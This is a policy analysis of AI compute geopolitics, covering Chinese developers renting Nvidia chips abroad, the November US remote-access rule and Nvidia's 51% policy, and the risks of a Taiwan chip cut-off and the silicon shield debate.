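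ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute, including what it rents, at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and a separate ChinaTalk estimate based on workloads was 2.8 million. King's lower figure would be about a quarter of either total. That is close to the Institute for Progress's projection, reported in UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, that rentals would supply 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. Three-quarters of the rented compute would be in Southeast Asia. If these figures and the middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) are right, China gets about as much compute from renting as from smuggling.

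### Why chips are scarce in China

Chinese developers rent abroad largely because they can't get enough chips at home. Tom's Hardware reports that China's own chip companies will supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand far above 5 million. Huawei should account for 1.6 million, Alibaba and Baidu for about a million, and Cambricon for 300,000. Factories outside China make about a million of the 3.5 million. The National Law Review explains that the November rule tightens the checks these factories must make on Chinese designers, so that supply could shrink.

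Beijing has made the shortage worse by letting in only small numbers of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters hoped this would take sales from Huawei and keep Chinese AI on American hardware, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* explains Beijing's limits as a way to protect China's own chip industry. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November, and Nvidia said that month that it had stopped selling them under licence, as Eastland reports.

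An H200 counts the same as an H100 under the American limit. If King's lower figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong could therefore replace most of the compute China rents. Chinese officials seem to think rentals threaten Huawei less than imports do, since they have held back H200 imports but protested when the United States restricted rentals.

### The case for cutting off rentals

Supporters of restrictions think it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip while allowing anyone to use it over a network. Battlefield weapons may need their own chips, but a rented cluster is enough to train a frontier model or analyse intelligence. The developer can then bring the model back to China and run it on Chinese chips. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls.

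Renting also weakens the American government's bargaining position. Washington has used its control over chip licences to help secure rare earth minerals from China. It can't ask for much in return for H200 licences if Chinese companies can rent the B300, which has twice the memory. Supporters also worry that Chinese developers who catch up using American chips could take customers from the American companies that paid for much of the original research.

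The earlier formula for converting a compute advantage into time gives a rough idea of what a complete cut-off would achieve. If rentals provide 24% of China's compute, ending them would leave China with 76% of what it had and multiply the American advantage by 1/0.76, or 1.32:

extra lead = ln 1.32 / ln 5 ≈ 0.17 years

That is about two months, or nearly three if rentals provide 31%. The effect could be larger, because the leading Chinese developers seem to do much of their most demanding training abroad and would lose more than the national average. It could also be much smaller. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, Chinese companies would soon recover most of what they had lost, though with older chips.

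### The case for letting Chinese developers rent

Chips rented abroad stay in a building that someone outside China controls. If a training run on rented chips in Malaysia looked dangerous, the cloud company could lock the developer out the same day. If the run were on Huawei chips in China, only the developer, the operator or the Chinese authorities could stop it. People who mainly fear losing control of AI have a reason to prefer the rented chips, provided someone monitors what runs on them.

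Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor their customers' work, though they have the technical means. Tan points out that an American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, which might reveal what Chinese developers can do. This would work best with a company such as Oracle and much less well with a small Singaporean one. If Chinese developers choose third countries partly to avoid American surveillance, the government may get the least information from the places where most of the renting happens.

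Chinese tenants also bring in a lot of money. They are the biggest customers of Southeast Asian data centres, and a Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it is "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Nvidia argues that the United States can't win the AI race if the world's infrastructure depends on foreign chips. Chinese developers that keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, have less reason to switch to Huawei's equivalent.

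Renting abroad probably has little effect on Huawei for now. Chinese chipmakers can't meet the demand they already have, so they lose few, if any, sales when a developer rents from Oracle. Renting would matter more if Chinese production caught up, because developers used to Nvidia's software might then hesitate to switch.

Chinese retaliation is a more immediate concern. When the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed broad limits on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

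Tan also describes cloud controls as a measure that the United States can use only once. By this argument, Washington should let Chinese companies come to rely on rented compute and cut them off only if their AI becomes much more threatening. This strategy works only if American officials recognise the danger before the important training run ends and are then willing to act.

### Nvidia's 51% rule

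Nvidia began limiting rentals before the government did. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Financial Times, Nvidia told all its cloud partners worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The instructions, which Nvidia had not confirmed, were verbal and applied only to new deals. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a similar CNBC report that Nvidia would refuse to supply customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

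This is close to the line in the older American rule, so it may have been meant to keep Nvidia's customers out of legal trouble. It would discourage companies from building data centres purely for Chinese tenants, but it would do little to prevent large training runs. With as many chips per gigawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 49% of a one-gigawatt site would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 600 times the limit the government later set.

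### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspected it of helping those customers get restricted chips, but Megaspeed has denied diverting any illegally.

The scandal exposed a dispute within the government. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS issued the rule on 16 November, eight days after Huang's admission. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said that the controversy around Huang had driven the rule.

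This history counts against keeping cloud controls in reserve for an emergency. Officials seem to have delayed a much smaller step because they feared China's reaction. The government later acted during a spy scandal, not because anyone had found a dangerous model in training.

### What the November rule has stopped

The rule affected new deals within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million contract to rent B300 chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, although 15% is more typical. Cloud companies and their lenders had been asking Chinese customers for larger advance payments in case Washington banned the rentals.

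Nvidia then told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* adds that banks were withholding about $500 million of credit from Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company with a contract to supply ByteDance. By 5 December, the freeze on server shipments had spread beyond the region, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026).

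Operators whose chips already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply. As of early December, there were no public reports of a data centre switching off a cluster that was running for a Chinese customer. Operators that carry on without a licence are threatened mainly with losing future American exports, so the chips they already have would keep working.

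China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said the rule broke an understanding between the two countries. The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Chinese companies have mostly declined to comment, but they had taken the threat seriously enough to start reserving foreign capacity as soon as the scandal became public.

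The host countries have reacted more mildly. Malaysia's trade minister said companies that want to stay in the market must follow American regulations, and Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access to chips for its companies, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce warned that some new data centres might never be finished. These early reactions give little reason to think the region will turn to Chinese suppliers, which have few chips to export.

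### Nobody can recall a finished model

Cutting off a developer's access to a cluster doesn't affect a model the developer has already downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2.8 terabytes of weights, which a developer could download over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about six hours. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot released K3 with open weights that same month, so shutting down the Thai site immediately would not have taken the model away from anyone.

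A long warning period makes this problem worse. If all of Tencent's 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia were already running, they could do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the 90 days the rule allows, or 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To stop a particular model, a government has to act without notice, before training ends.

Cutting off chips can still limit how widely a developer deploys its model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of K3's launch because it had run short of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. As long as chips are scarce in China, a developer that serves its users from rented clusters will keep depending on the companies that rent them out.

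It would therefore be reasonable to treat renting for inference more leniently than renting for training. The November rule doesn't distinguish between the two, and its main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content. The distinction would also be hard to enforce, because a customer can use the same chips for either job, and the later stages of training consist largely of generating answers, as inference does. An operator would have to examine its customers' work much more closely than most do now.

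### What Congress may add

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access to controlled technology as it does exports, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators from both parties sponsor a companion bill, but the Senate has not voted on it. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

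Similar provisions may become law by another route. On 4 December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared the AI Overwatch Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The act includes measures against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If it passes, BIS should be better able to defend its authority to regulate rentals.

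The Remote Access Security Act would also cover data centres inside the United States. Tan thinks it makes sense to close both routes together, because Chinese companies might otherwise rent from American sites. People who see renting as a form of control could welcome a move to American sites, because American officials could get a court order to inspect or stop a Chinese training run in Virginia, which they can't easily do in Johor. But the Chinese developer would still get the model if nobody stopped the run.

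### Evidence that would decide it

The licence applications due by February should give the American government its first systematic count of large Chinese rentals abroad. If those rentals total close to King's lower figure, a ban would gain a few months at most. If they total several million H100-equivalents, they have supplied more computing power than all the chips inside China, and the case for a ban is much stronger.

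DeepSeek trains in China, while Alibaba and ByteDance have relied on foreign clusters, so comparing their progress is useful. If Alibaba's and ByteDance's next models fall well behind DeepSeek's after February, renting was giving them something they couldn't easily replace. If all three keep roughly the same pace, the ban probably achieved little, unless the government had granted enough licences for the rentals to continue. Huawei's sales would be weaker evidence of whether the ban helped Chinese chipmakers, since Huawei can sell everything it makes either way. Developers rewriting their software for Huawei's chips would be stronger evidence.

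No cloud company or intelligence agency is publicly known to have noticed dangerous work on rented chips and stopped it in time. The argument for keeping rentals depends on at least one such case. Intelligence agencies may know of one, or may have learned enough from watching Chinese customers to justify the risk. Members of Congress could ask them in a closed hearing before voting to end rentals.

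## How far AI compute depends on Taiwan, and what a cut-off would do

The same group of factories in Taiwan makes most of the chips that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia and most of those that Anthropic rents in the United States. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade or a war could stop nearly all growth in AI compute outside China. Some people who fear losing control of AI might welcome the delay, but the few companies that own the chips already running would keep them, which should worry people who fear concentrated power.

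### Rival designers, one manufacturer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are competitors, but all rely on TSMC to make their AI chips. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) traces this to 1987, when Morris Chang founded TSMC to make chips only for other companies. Customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor, because TSMC had no chips of its own to sell. TSMC now makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, and only Samsung and Intel make the rest, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

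A chip designer can't quickly switch manufacturers. Each manufacturer has its own process, so engineers have to rework the design, and Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that getting a chip working on a new process takes years. Samsung and Intel therefore offer some protection against a long interruption but very little against a sudden one.

A fab starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface, and repeat this for dozens of layers over several months. Terms like "4-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" name successive generations of this process and no longer give the size of any particular part of the chip. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same space and use less power for the same work. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor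 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a generation, build the factories for it and reach high-volume production.

TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, places processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts that layer on a larger base. Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, combines two large processors and eight memory stacks this way. TSMC has about 95% of the advanced packaging market, according to World Journal's *紐時：美砸重金扶植半導體 仍高度依賴台積電*, which relays a New York Times report from June 2026. Analysts cited in the article thought TSMC's CoWoS capacity fell about 30% short of demand.

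### Bottlenecks in other countries

A stoppage in South Korea would also disrupt the production of AI chips. Without memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, TSMC would soon have many processors it couldn't finish. SK Hynix in turn relies on TSMC to make the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks.

If ASML in the Netherlands stopped supplying its lithography machines, companies couldn't equip new leading-edge fabs. Existing fabs would keep running until a machine needed a part that only ASML supplies. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals and about half of the silicon wafers. Chipmakers can stockpile wafers, but the chemicals degrade within months.

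China also controls a bottleneck. The Stimson Center reports that Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals used in semiconductors, and that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. TSMC kept growing anyway, so it withstood at least that shortage. Moving fabs to Arizona removes none of these dependencies, because the American fabs need the same machines, memory and chemicals.

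### What Arizona makes now

TSMC's first fab in Arizona began volume production in late 2024. Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies, estimates that it makes about 30,000 wafers a month on a 4-nanometre process, while Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month. He puts the fab at 10% to 12% of TSMC's supply and thinks it helps but can't greatly change the situation. These figures come from a New York Times report of December 2026, relayed in 聯合新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*. The 10% to 12% seems to compare Arizona's output with Taiwan's, and Arizona's share of the two combined is 9% to 11%.

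TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the Arizona fab's yield, the share of chips that work, was as good as at the company's flagship fab in Taiwan. But Arizona's technology is about two generations behind, and it will probably stay behind. Taiwanese rules require overseas fabs to lag by at least one generation, partly to give the United States a reason to help defend the island. TSMC also has an engineering reason for the lag. In The Business Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips*, Huang told Bloomberg that a new process has to start near the researchers who developed it and can move abroad only once it is stable.

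An older process can still make a lot of AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses a 4-nanometre process, and each chip contains two processors of about 800 square millimetres. About 60 of these processors fit on a wafer. If 80% of them work, a wafer yields 24 Blackwell chips, and 30,000 wafers a month yield about 8.6 million chips a year. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, that is nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, about as much AI compute as sellers had shipped in total by the end of 2025. Most of the wafers currently go to other products. Apple is the Arizona fab's largest customer and expects more than 100 million chips from it this year. In an emergency, though, the American government could presumably give AI chips priority.

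But those 20 million H100-equivalents would be useless without packaging, and chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan to be packaged. The United States has about 3% of the world's chip packaging capacity. The Biden administration awarded $1.1 billion to a packaging research centre in Arizona, but the Trump administration effectively ended the project. A professor who helped plan the centre told the New York Times that this left the country more dependent on TSMC.

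American policy has concentrated on fabs, which are much larger and more expensive than packaging plants. For AI, a few packaging plants might reduce the dependence on Taiwan more than several additional fabs would.

### The $265 billion plan and the 40% dispute

TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in 2020 and has since expanded the plan several times, to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The money is for ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). At a groundbreaking on 4 December, President Trump repeatedly gave the total as $365 billion. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC confirmed the $265 billion figure and has no timeline for reaching it. Wei told investors in July that the schedule would depend on the market,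 and Huang has said that Arizona is short of construction workers.

The latest expansion followed a January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan. Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in the American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit to support such investment. Companies that build enough in the United States can avoid some American tariffs on chips.

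American officials want more than this. The Stimson Center describes the goal as follows: by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, the United States would make at home 40% of the advanced chips it needs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in December that the share would go to 40% and then 50%. Taiwan's government answered in February that moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States was "impossible", according to a Reuters report that the Stimson Center cites.

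The two governments seem to be talking about different amounts. Moving 40% of Taiwan's present capacity would mean shifting 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, which would make TSMC's Arizona operation four or five times as large as it is now. The American goal is smaller, at 40% of what American companies currently need. If they buy about three-quarters of TSMC's advanced wafers, that is roughly 85,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. Three Arizona fabs the size of the first would nearly supply that, and the third could open in 2028.

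But demand will grow. TSMC expected its revenue to rise by more than 40% in 2026 alone, so the same 40% share would take far more wafers by 2029. Both versions of the target look out of reach by that date. Wei said in April 2025 that TSMC itself aimed to have around 30% of its 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity in Arizona once the site was complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. That was before the latest $100 billion, but TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, so Taiwan's share may fall quite slowly.

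### What a halt would do to the compute supply

Suppose production stopped just as the world's stock of AI compute was about to triple in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. After a year, the stock would still be 1 instead of 3, so the world would have a third of the compute it had expected. If the stock normally grows g-fold a year and production stops for t years, then

share of expected compute left = 1/gᵗ

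| Normal growth per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| 2.5-fold | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 2-fold | 71% | 50% | 25% |

The middle row may be the most realistic now because it matches the recent growth in chip sales. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant.

The table assumes that all AI chip production stops. Huawei would probably continue, and companies that use Samsung or Intel might too. If a tenth of the normal supply continued through a one-year cut-off, in a year when total compute would otherwise have tripled, the total at the end would be (1 + 0.1 × 2)/3, or 40%, of what it would have been, instead of 33%.

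The shortage would also take time to affect owners, because they would still have chips to install. At the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents shipped were running. Owners could have raised their working compute by 25% to 67% by installing the rest, without any new deliveries.

If the factories survived and production resumed at its old pace after a year, the world would have its compute about a year later than planned. The loss would be far greater if the factories were destroyed. Wei has said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that assumes peacetime, experienced engineers and a steady supply of machines. Even if compute would otherwise only have doubled each year, three years without production would leave the world with an eighth of the compute people had expected.

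### Who would gain from a freeze

Chips already in data centres can keep working without supplies from Taiwan, as long as they have electricity, cooling and occasional repairs. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, 86% would still be running after three years.

Most of these chips would belong to the five hyperscalers, and a new company could buy some only if an existing owner agreed to sell. Developers that rent compute would also struggle to get enough. Anthropic, for example, is still waiting for much of the capacity it has contracted for, and some of its suppliers would need their remaining chips for their own models. Google would be in a much stronger position because it can decide how much of its own compute to rent out. Europe's AI gigafactories, which are due to open in 2028 or later, might have no chips.

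AI would keep improving during a halt, though more slowly. Developers would get no new chips, but they could still run longer training jobs and find more efficient methods. A developer that uses half its compute for inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, could also roughly double its compute for training and research by turning away users. It could do that only once, and it would lose most of its revenue.

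China would lose less from a cut-off than the United States. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would mainly cut everyone off from Taiwanese production, while Chinese chipmaking would suffer less. A reader's comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* goes further, suggesting that China could end up with about as much compute as the United States by cutting off the American supply.

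China could catch up with the United States in AI compute, but not quickly. If the American stock stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would close the present sevenfold gap in about 2.8 years (ln 7 / ln 2). At 50% growth a year, it would take nearly five. Even these rates may be too high for a country at war, since Chinese chipmakers use foreign tools and memory, and Chinese designers still rely partly on factories abroad. But the American lead would shrink every month, and American developers would have less room to slow down for safety.

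A freeze would help with one part of compute governance, because inspectors could count a fixed stock of chips much more easily than one that triples every year. But they would need both governments to cooperate, which is hard to imagine during a war between them, and Huawei would be adding chips in places the inspectors couldn't visit. *Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, forecasts that an invasion would make the world more dangerous overall. It estimates that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance that a man-made catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, with 0.9 points coming from nuclear war and 0.6 from AI and engineered diseases together. This is one analyst's judgement, but it goes against the idea that a war would make AI safer by slowing it down.

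### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

How long a halt lasted would depend on what China did.

| Action | What it involves | Effect on chip production | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | China's coast guard inspects ships and turns some back | Continues while fuel and materials arrive; chips can leave by air | Probably weeks |
| Blockade | China's armed forces close the sea and air routes | Stops when fuel or materials run out | Months, if the fabs are undamaged |
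| Invasion | Troops land after missile and air attacks | Probably stops at once | Years, if ever |

Chips are light and valuable enough to travel by plane, so a quarantine that affected only ships would not stop exports directly. Energy is the bigger weakness, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates about half its electricity. If tanker operators stopped deliveries because they couldn't get insurance, the government would soon have to choose between supplying electricity to fabs and to homes, so a quarantine could halt chip production without China announcing a cut-off.

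In an invasion, one side or the other would probably destroy much of the industry. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* doubts that China would gain much from capturing the fabs, because TSMC's advantage depends on engineers who might refuse to cooperate. Stratechery points out that China could also stop production with missiles alone, and thinks it would have a strong reason to do so if only the United States had AI that gave it an overwhelming military advantage.

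Estimates of the economic cost vary widely. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned a confidential report on a blockade of Taiwan, according to iClarified's *Inside the Secret Briefings That Pushed Apple to Move Chip Production* (2026). SemiWiki, summarising the same New York Times investigation, says the report projected an 11% fall in American output and a larger fall in China. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics published much lower estimates for a year-long blockade, with output falling by 3.3% in the United States, 8.9% in China and 5% worldwide. For a war that drew in the United States, it estimated falls of 6.7%, 16.7% and about 10%.

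The two estimates for a blockade differ more than threefold for the United States. Because the industry's report is confidential, outsiders can't check how long a blockade it assumes or how easily it assumes companies could find other chips. The industry also had an interest in a high number, since Congress was debating subsidies for American fabs that year. But both estimates predate most of the AI spending boom, which now drives much of American growth and has left banks and investors with large loans secured on chips. A cut-off today could well cost the United States more than Bloomberg Economics estimated. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in January 2026 that it would be "an economic apocalypse".

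### Will the factories open in time?

The dates for Arizona matter most to people who expect AI to start doing AI research itself within a few years.

| Date | What should open in Arizona |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2027 | TSMC's second fab, on a 3-nanometre process |
| 2028 | TSMC's third fab, at the earliest, and a packaging plant owned by Amkor |
| 2028 or 2029 | TSMC's first advanced packaging plant |
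| No date | Most of the remaining fabs in the $265 billion plan |

The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) gives the date for the second fab, and 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* gives the date for the third. Amkor, an American company, is the world's second-largest chip packaging firm. Focus Taiwan reports that Amkor signed an agreement with TSMC in June 2026 to package chips in Arizona, and TrendForce expects Amkor's plant to start production in 2028. New plants usually need time to reach full output, so 2029 looks like the first year the United States could make large numbers of its best AI chips from start to finish. Even then, the memory would mostly come from South Korea.

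*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. If it is about right, or if Anthropic soon reaches the speed-up it has warned investors about, nearly every advanced AI chip will still pass through Taiwan when that happens. American intelligence officials have warned chip executives that China might be ready to move against Taiwan by 2027. Forethought's longer range of five to ten years from April 2025 would give the American plants time to open, but they would probably still make well under half of the world's advanced chips.

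A cut-off after AI begins to automate research would hold every developer back if progress still needed more chips. But if better algorithms were enough, the developer with the most chips when supplies stopped could keep improving its models, and its competitors could not buy the hardware to catch up.

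## Does moving chip production out of Taiwan make conflict more or less likely?

Building chip factories elsewhere could reduce the severe damage that a cut-off from Taiwan would do. But some strategists think the world's need for Taiwan's chips helps keep the peace, and that moving production could make war more likely. They fear a Chinese attack on Taiwan that draws in the United States and sets two nuclear powers against each other.

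### The silicon shield

According to the silicon shield theory, China and the rest of the world need Taiwan's chips, and a war would stop the factories that make them. China would therefore hurt itself by attacking, and the United States and its allies would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. In this theory, Chinese leaders hold back because they can see this.

The claim that the factories would stop has the best support. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* notes that Taiwan's fabs need American and allied equipment, which the United States would presumably withhold from a Chinese occupier. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) adds that even ASML's lithography machines depend on German lasers and mirrors, and that ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a way to disable the machines remotely. This matters because an attacker that could capture TSMC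 and run it would gain a great deal. Japan, for example, seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War because it could use the oil once it held the wells.

A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal proposed that the United States and Taiwan threaten to destroy Taiwan's fabs. CFR considers such threats unnecessary and counterproductive. If the fabs would be useless to China anyway, the threat adds little deterrence, and the Taiwanese learn that their main protector has plans to wreck their most important industry.

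Not everyone in China sees the fabs as a reason for caution. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* reports that in May 2022 Chen Wenling, a former chief economist of a think tank under China's main economic planning agency, argued that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. Chen has no military authority, and the remark may tell us little about what Chinese leaders believe.

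The most common objection to the theory is that China's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with chips. China wanted unification long before Taiwan made any semiconductors. CFR thinks China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. China's public statements also focus on Taiwan's status. After Taiwan and the United States reached their trade agreement in January 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson opposed any agreement between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with China, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, an Indonesian version of a CNBC report.

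This objection shows that chips can't guarantee peace, but they could still affect a decision to attack now or wait. CFR itself accepts that Taiwan's chip industry increases the losses from using force.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether economic costs deter governments. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large trade with Europe. Pham and Scholten reply that Russia could sell its oil and gas to other buyers, whereas China can't replace ASML's machines or American design software. They find that trade still deters conflict when it involves goods that a country can't get elsewhere. But no government has yet had to choose between a territory it considers its own and its supply of advanced chips.

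China might also gain control of TSMC without halting production. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military pressure on Taiwan's air and sea traffic cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. China then offers to buy 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at the lower price, and promises to protect traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts. The United States would have to fire the first shot to stop this. Western suppliers could still refuse to service the fabs, but that would cut off their own countries' chips.

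### Would the United States still defend Taiwan?

Pham and Scholten think that if the United States makes enough chips at home to get through a war over Taiwan, it will be less willing to defend the island. They see TSMC's fabs in Arizona as a sensible hedge but object to copying the whole supply chain inside the United States.

Taiwan's government seems to share some of this concern. After TSMC expanded its Arizona plan in July, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). CNBC reports that fabs abroad must stay two generations behind those in Taiwan, while other accounts say one.

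Taiwanese companies have more reason to move, because their customers want local factories and the US government is threatening tariffs. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, as saying that companies now have to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". An executive at ASE, the world's largest chip packaging company, agreed, saying he didn't think they had a choice.

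The opposite prediction is that American fabs would make the United States a more reliable defender of Taiwan. Suppose China blockaded Taiwan but offered to let chips through if the US Navy stayed away. A president might accept if the US economy depended on those chips, but could refuse if enough were made in Arizona. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that domestic chip production would improve countries' bargaining power.

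Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that dependence on Taiwan could also pull the United States into a war it would otherwise avoid. The Arizona fabs reduce that dependence, so someone who thinks the United States should stay out of a war over Taiwan could welcome them for the same reason they worry Taiwan's government.

The United States has reasons besides chips to support Taiwan. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in 1950, 37 years before TSMC existed. The United States also cares about its alliances with Japan and others, and many Americans want to protect a democracy. Moving some fabs won't change much if these reasons are enough to sustain American support. But if they are no longer enough, Taiwan is relying on its chip industry for that support while the United States pays to build the same industry at home.

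Taiwan can reduce this risk by making itself harder to invade. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei in June that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He added that it would be concerning if Taiwan spent too little on asymmetric defence, which means fairly cheap weapons, such as mobile missiles and sea mines, that a small country can use against a large one. Unlike the silicon shield, these weapons can deter an invasion even if American companies buy their chips elsewhere.

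TSMC's Arizona plants will probably have little effect on American commitment to Taiwan for the next few years. They make only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers and still send AI chips to Taiwan for packaging. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told CNBC that the silicon shield would stay strong until the end of the decade.

### Act now or wait?

Plans for new fabs could affect China's decisions before the fabs open. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that China would gain most from cutting off American chip supplies while the United States still depends on Taiwan. Once the Arizona fabs and packaging plants can meet more of America's demand, an attack would do less to slow American AI, so Chinese leaders who wanted to slow it would have a reason to act before then.

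Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also point to events that could make the next two years tense. Xi Jinping has told China's army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and the United States and Taiwan both elect presidents in 2028. But they see reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy, corruption scandals in the army and doubts about whether it is ready to fight. China may also think American companies exaggerate how soon they will build AGI.

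If American interest in Taiwan will fade once the Arizona fabs are running, China has another reason to wait, because it could take the island more easily in the 2030s than now. So relocation may encourage China to attack early if it mainly wants to slow American AI, and later if it mainly wants Taiwan.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that Chinese leaders care more about unification than about AI. That makes waiting look more attractive to them, unless they come to believe the United States will soon have AI powerful enough to stop them from ever taking Taiwan.

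### What export controls do to China's motives

China has more reason to spare TSMC if it can still get chips from Taiwan. The United States barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020, and in 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. Ben Thompson's *Chips and China* (Stratechery, October 2022) argued that these restrictions made Taiwan less safe, because China would have less reason to keep TSMC running if it could no longer get the company's chips.

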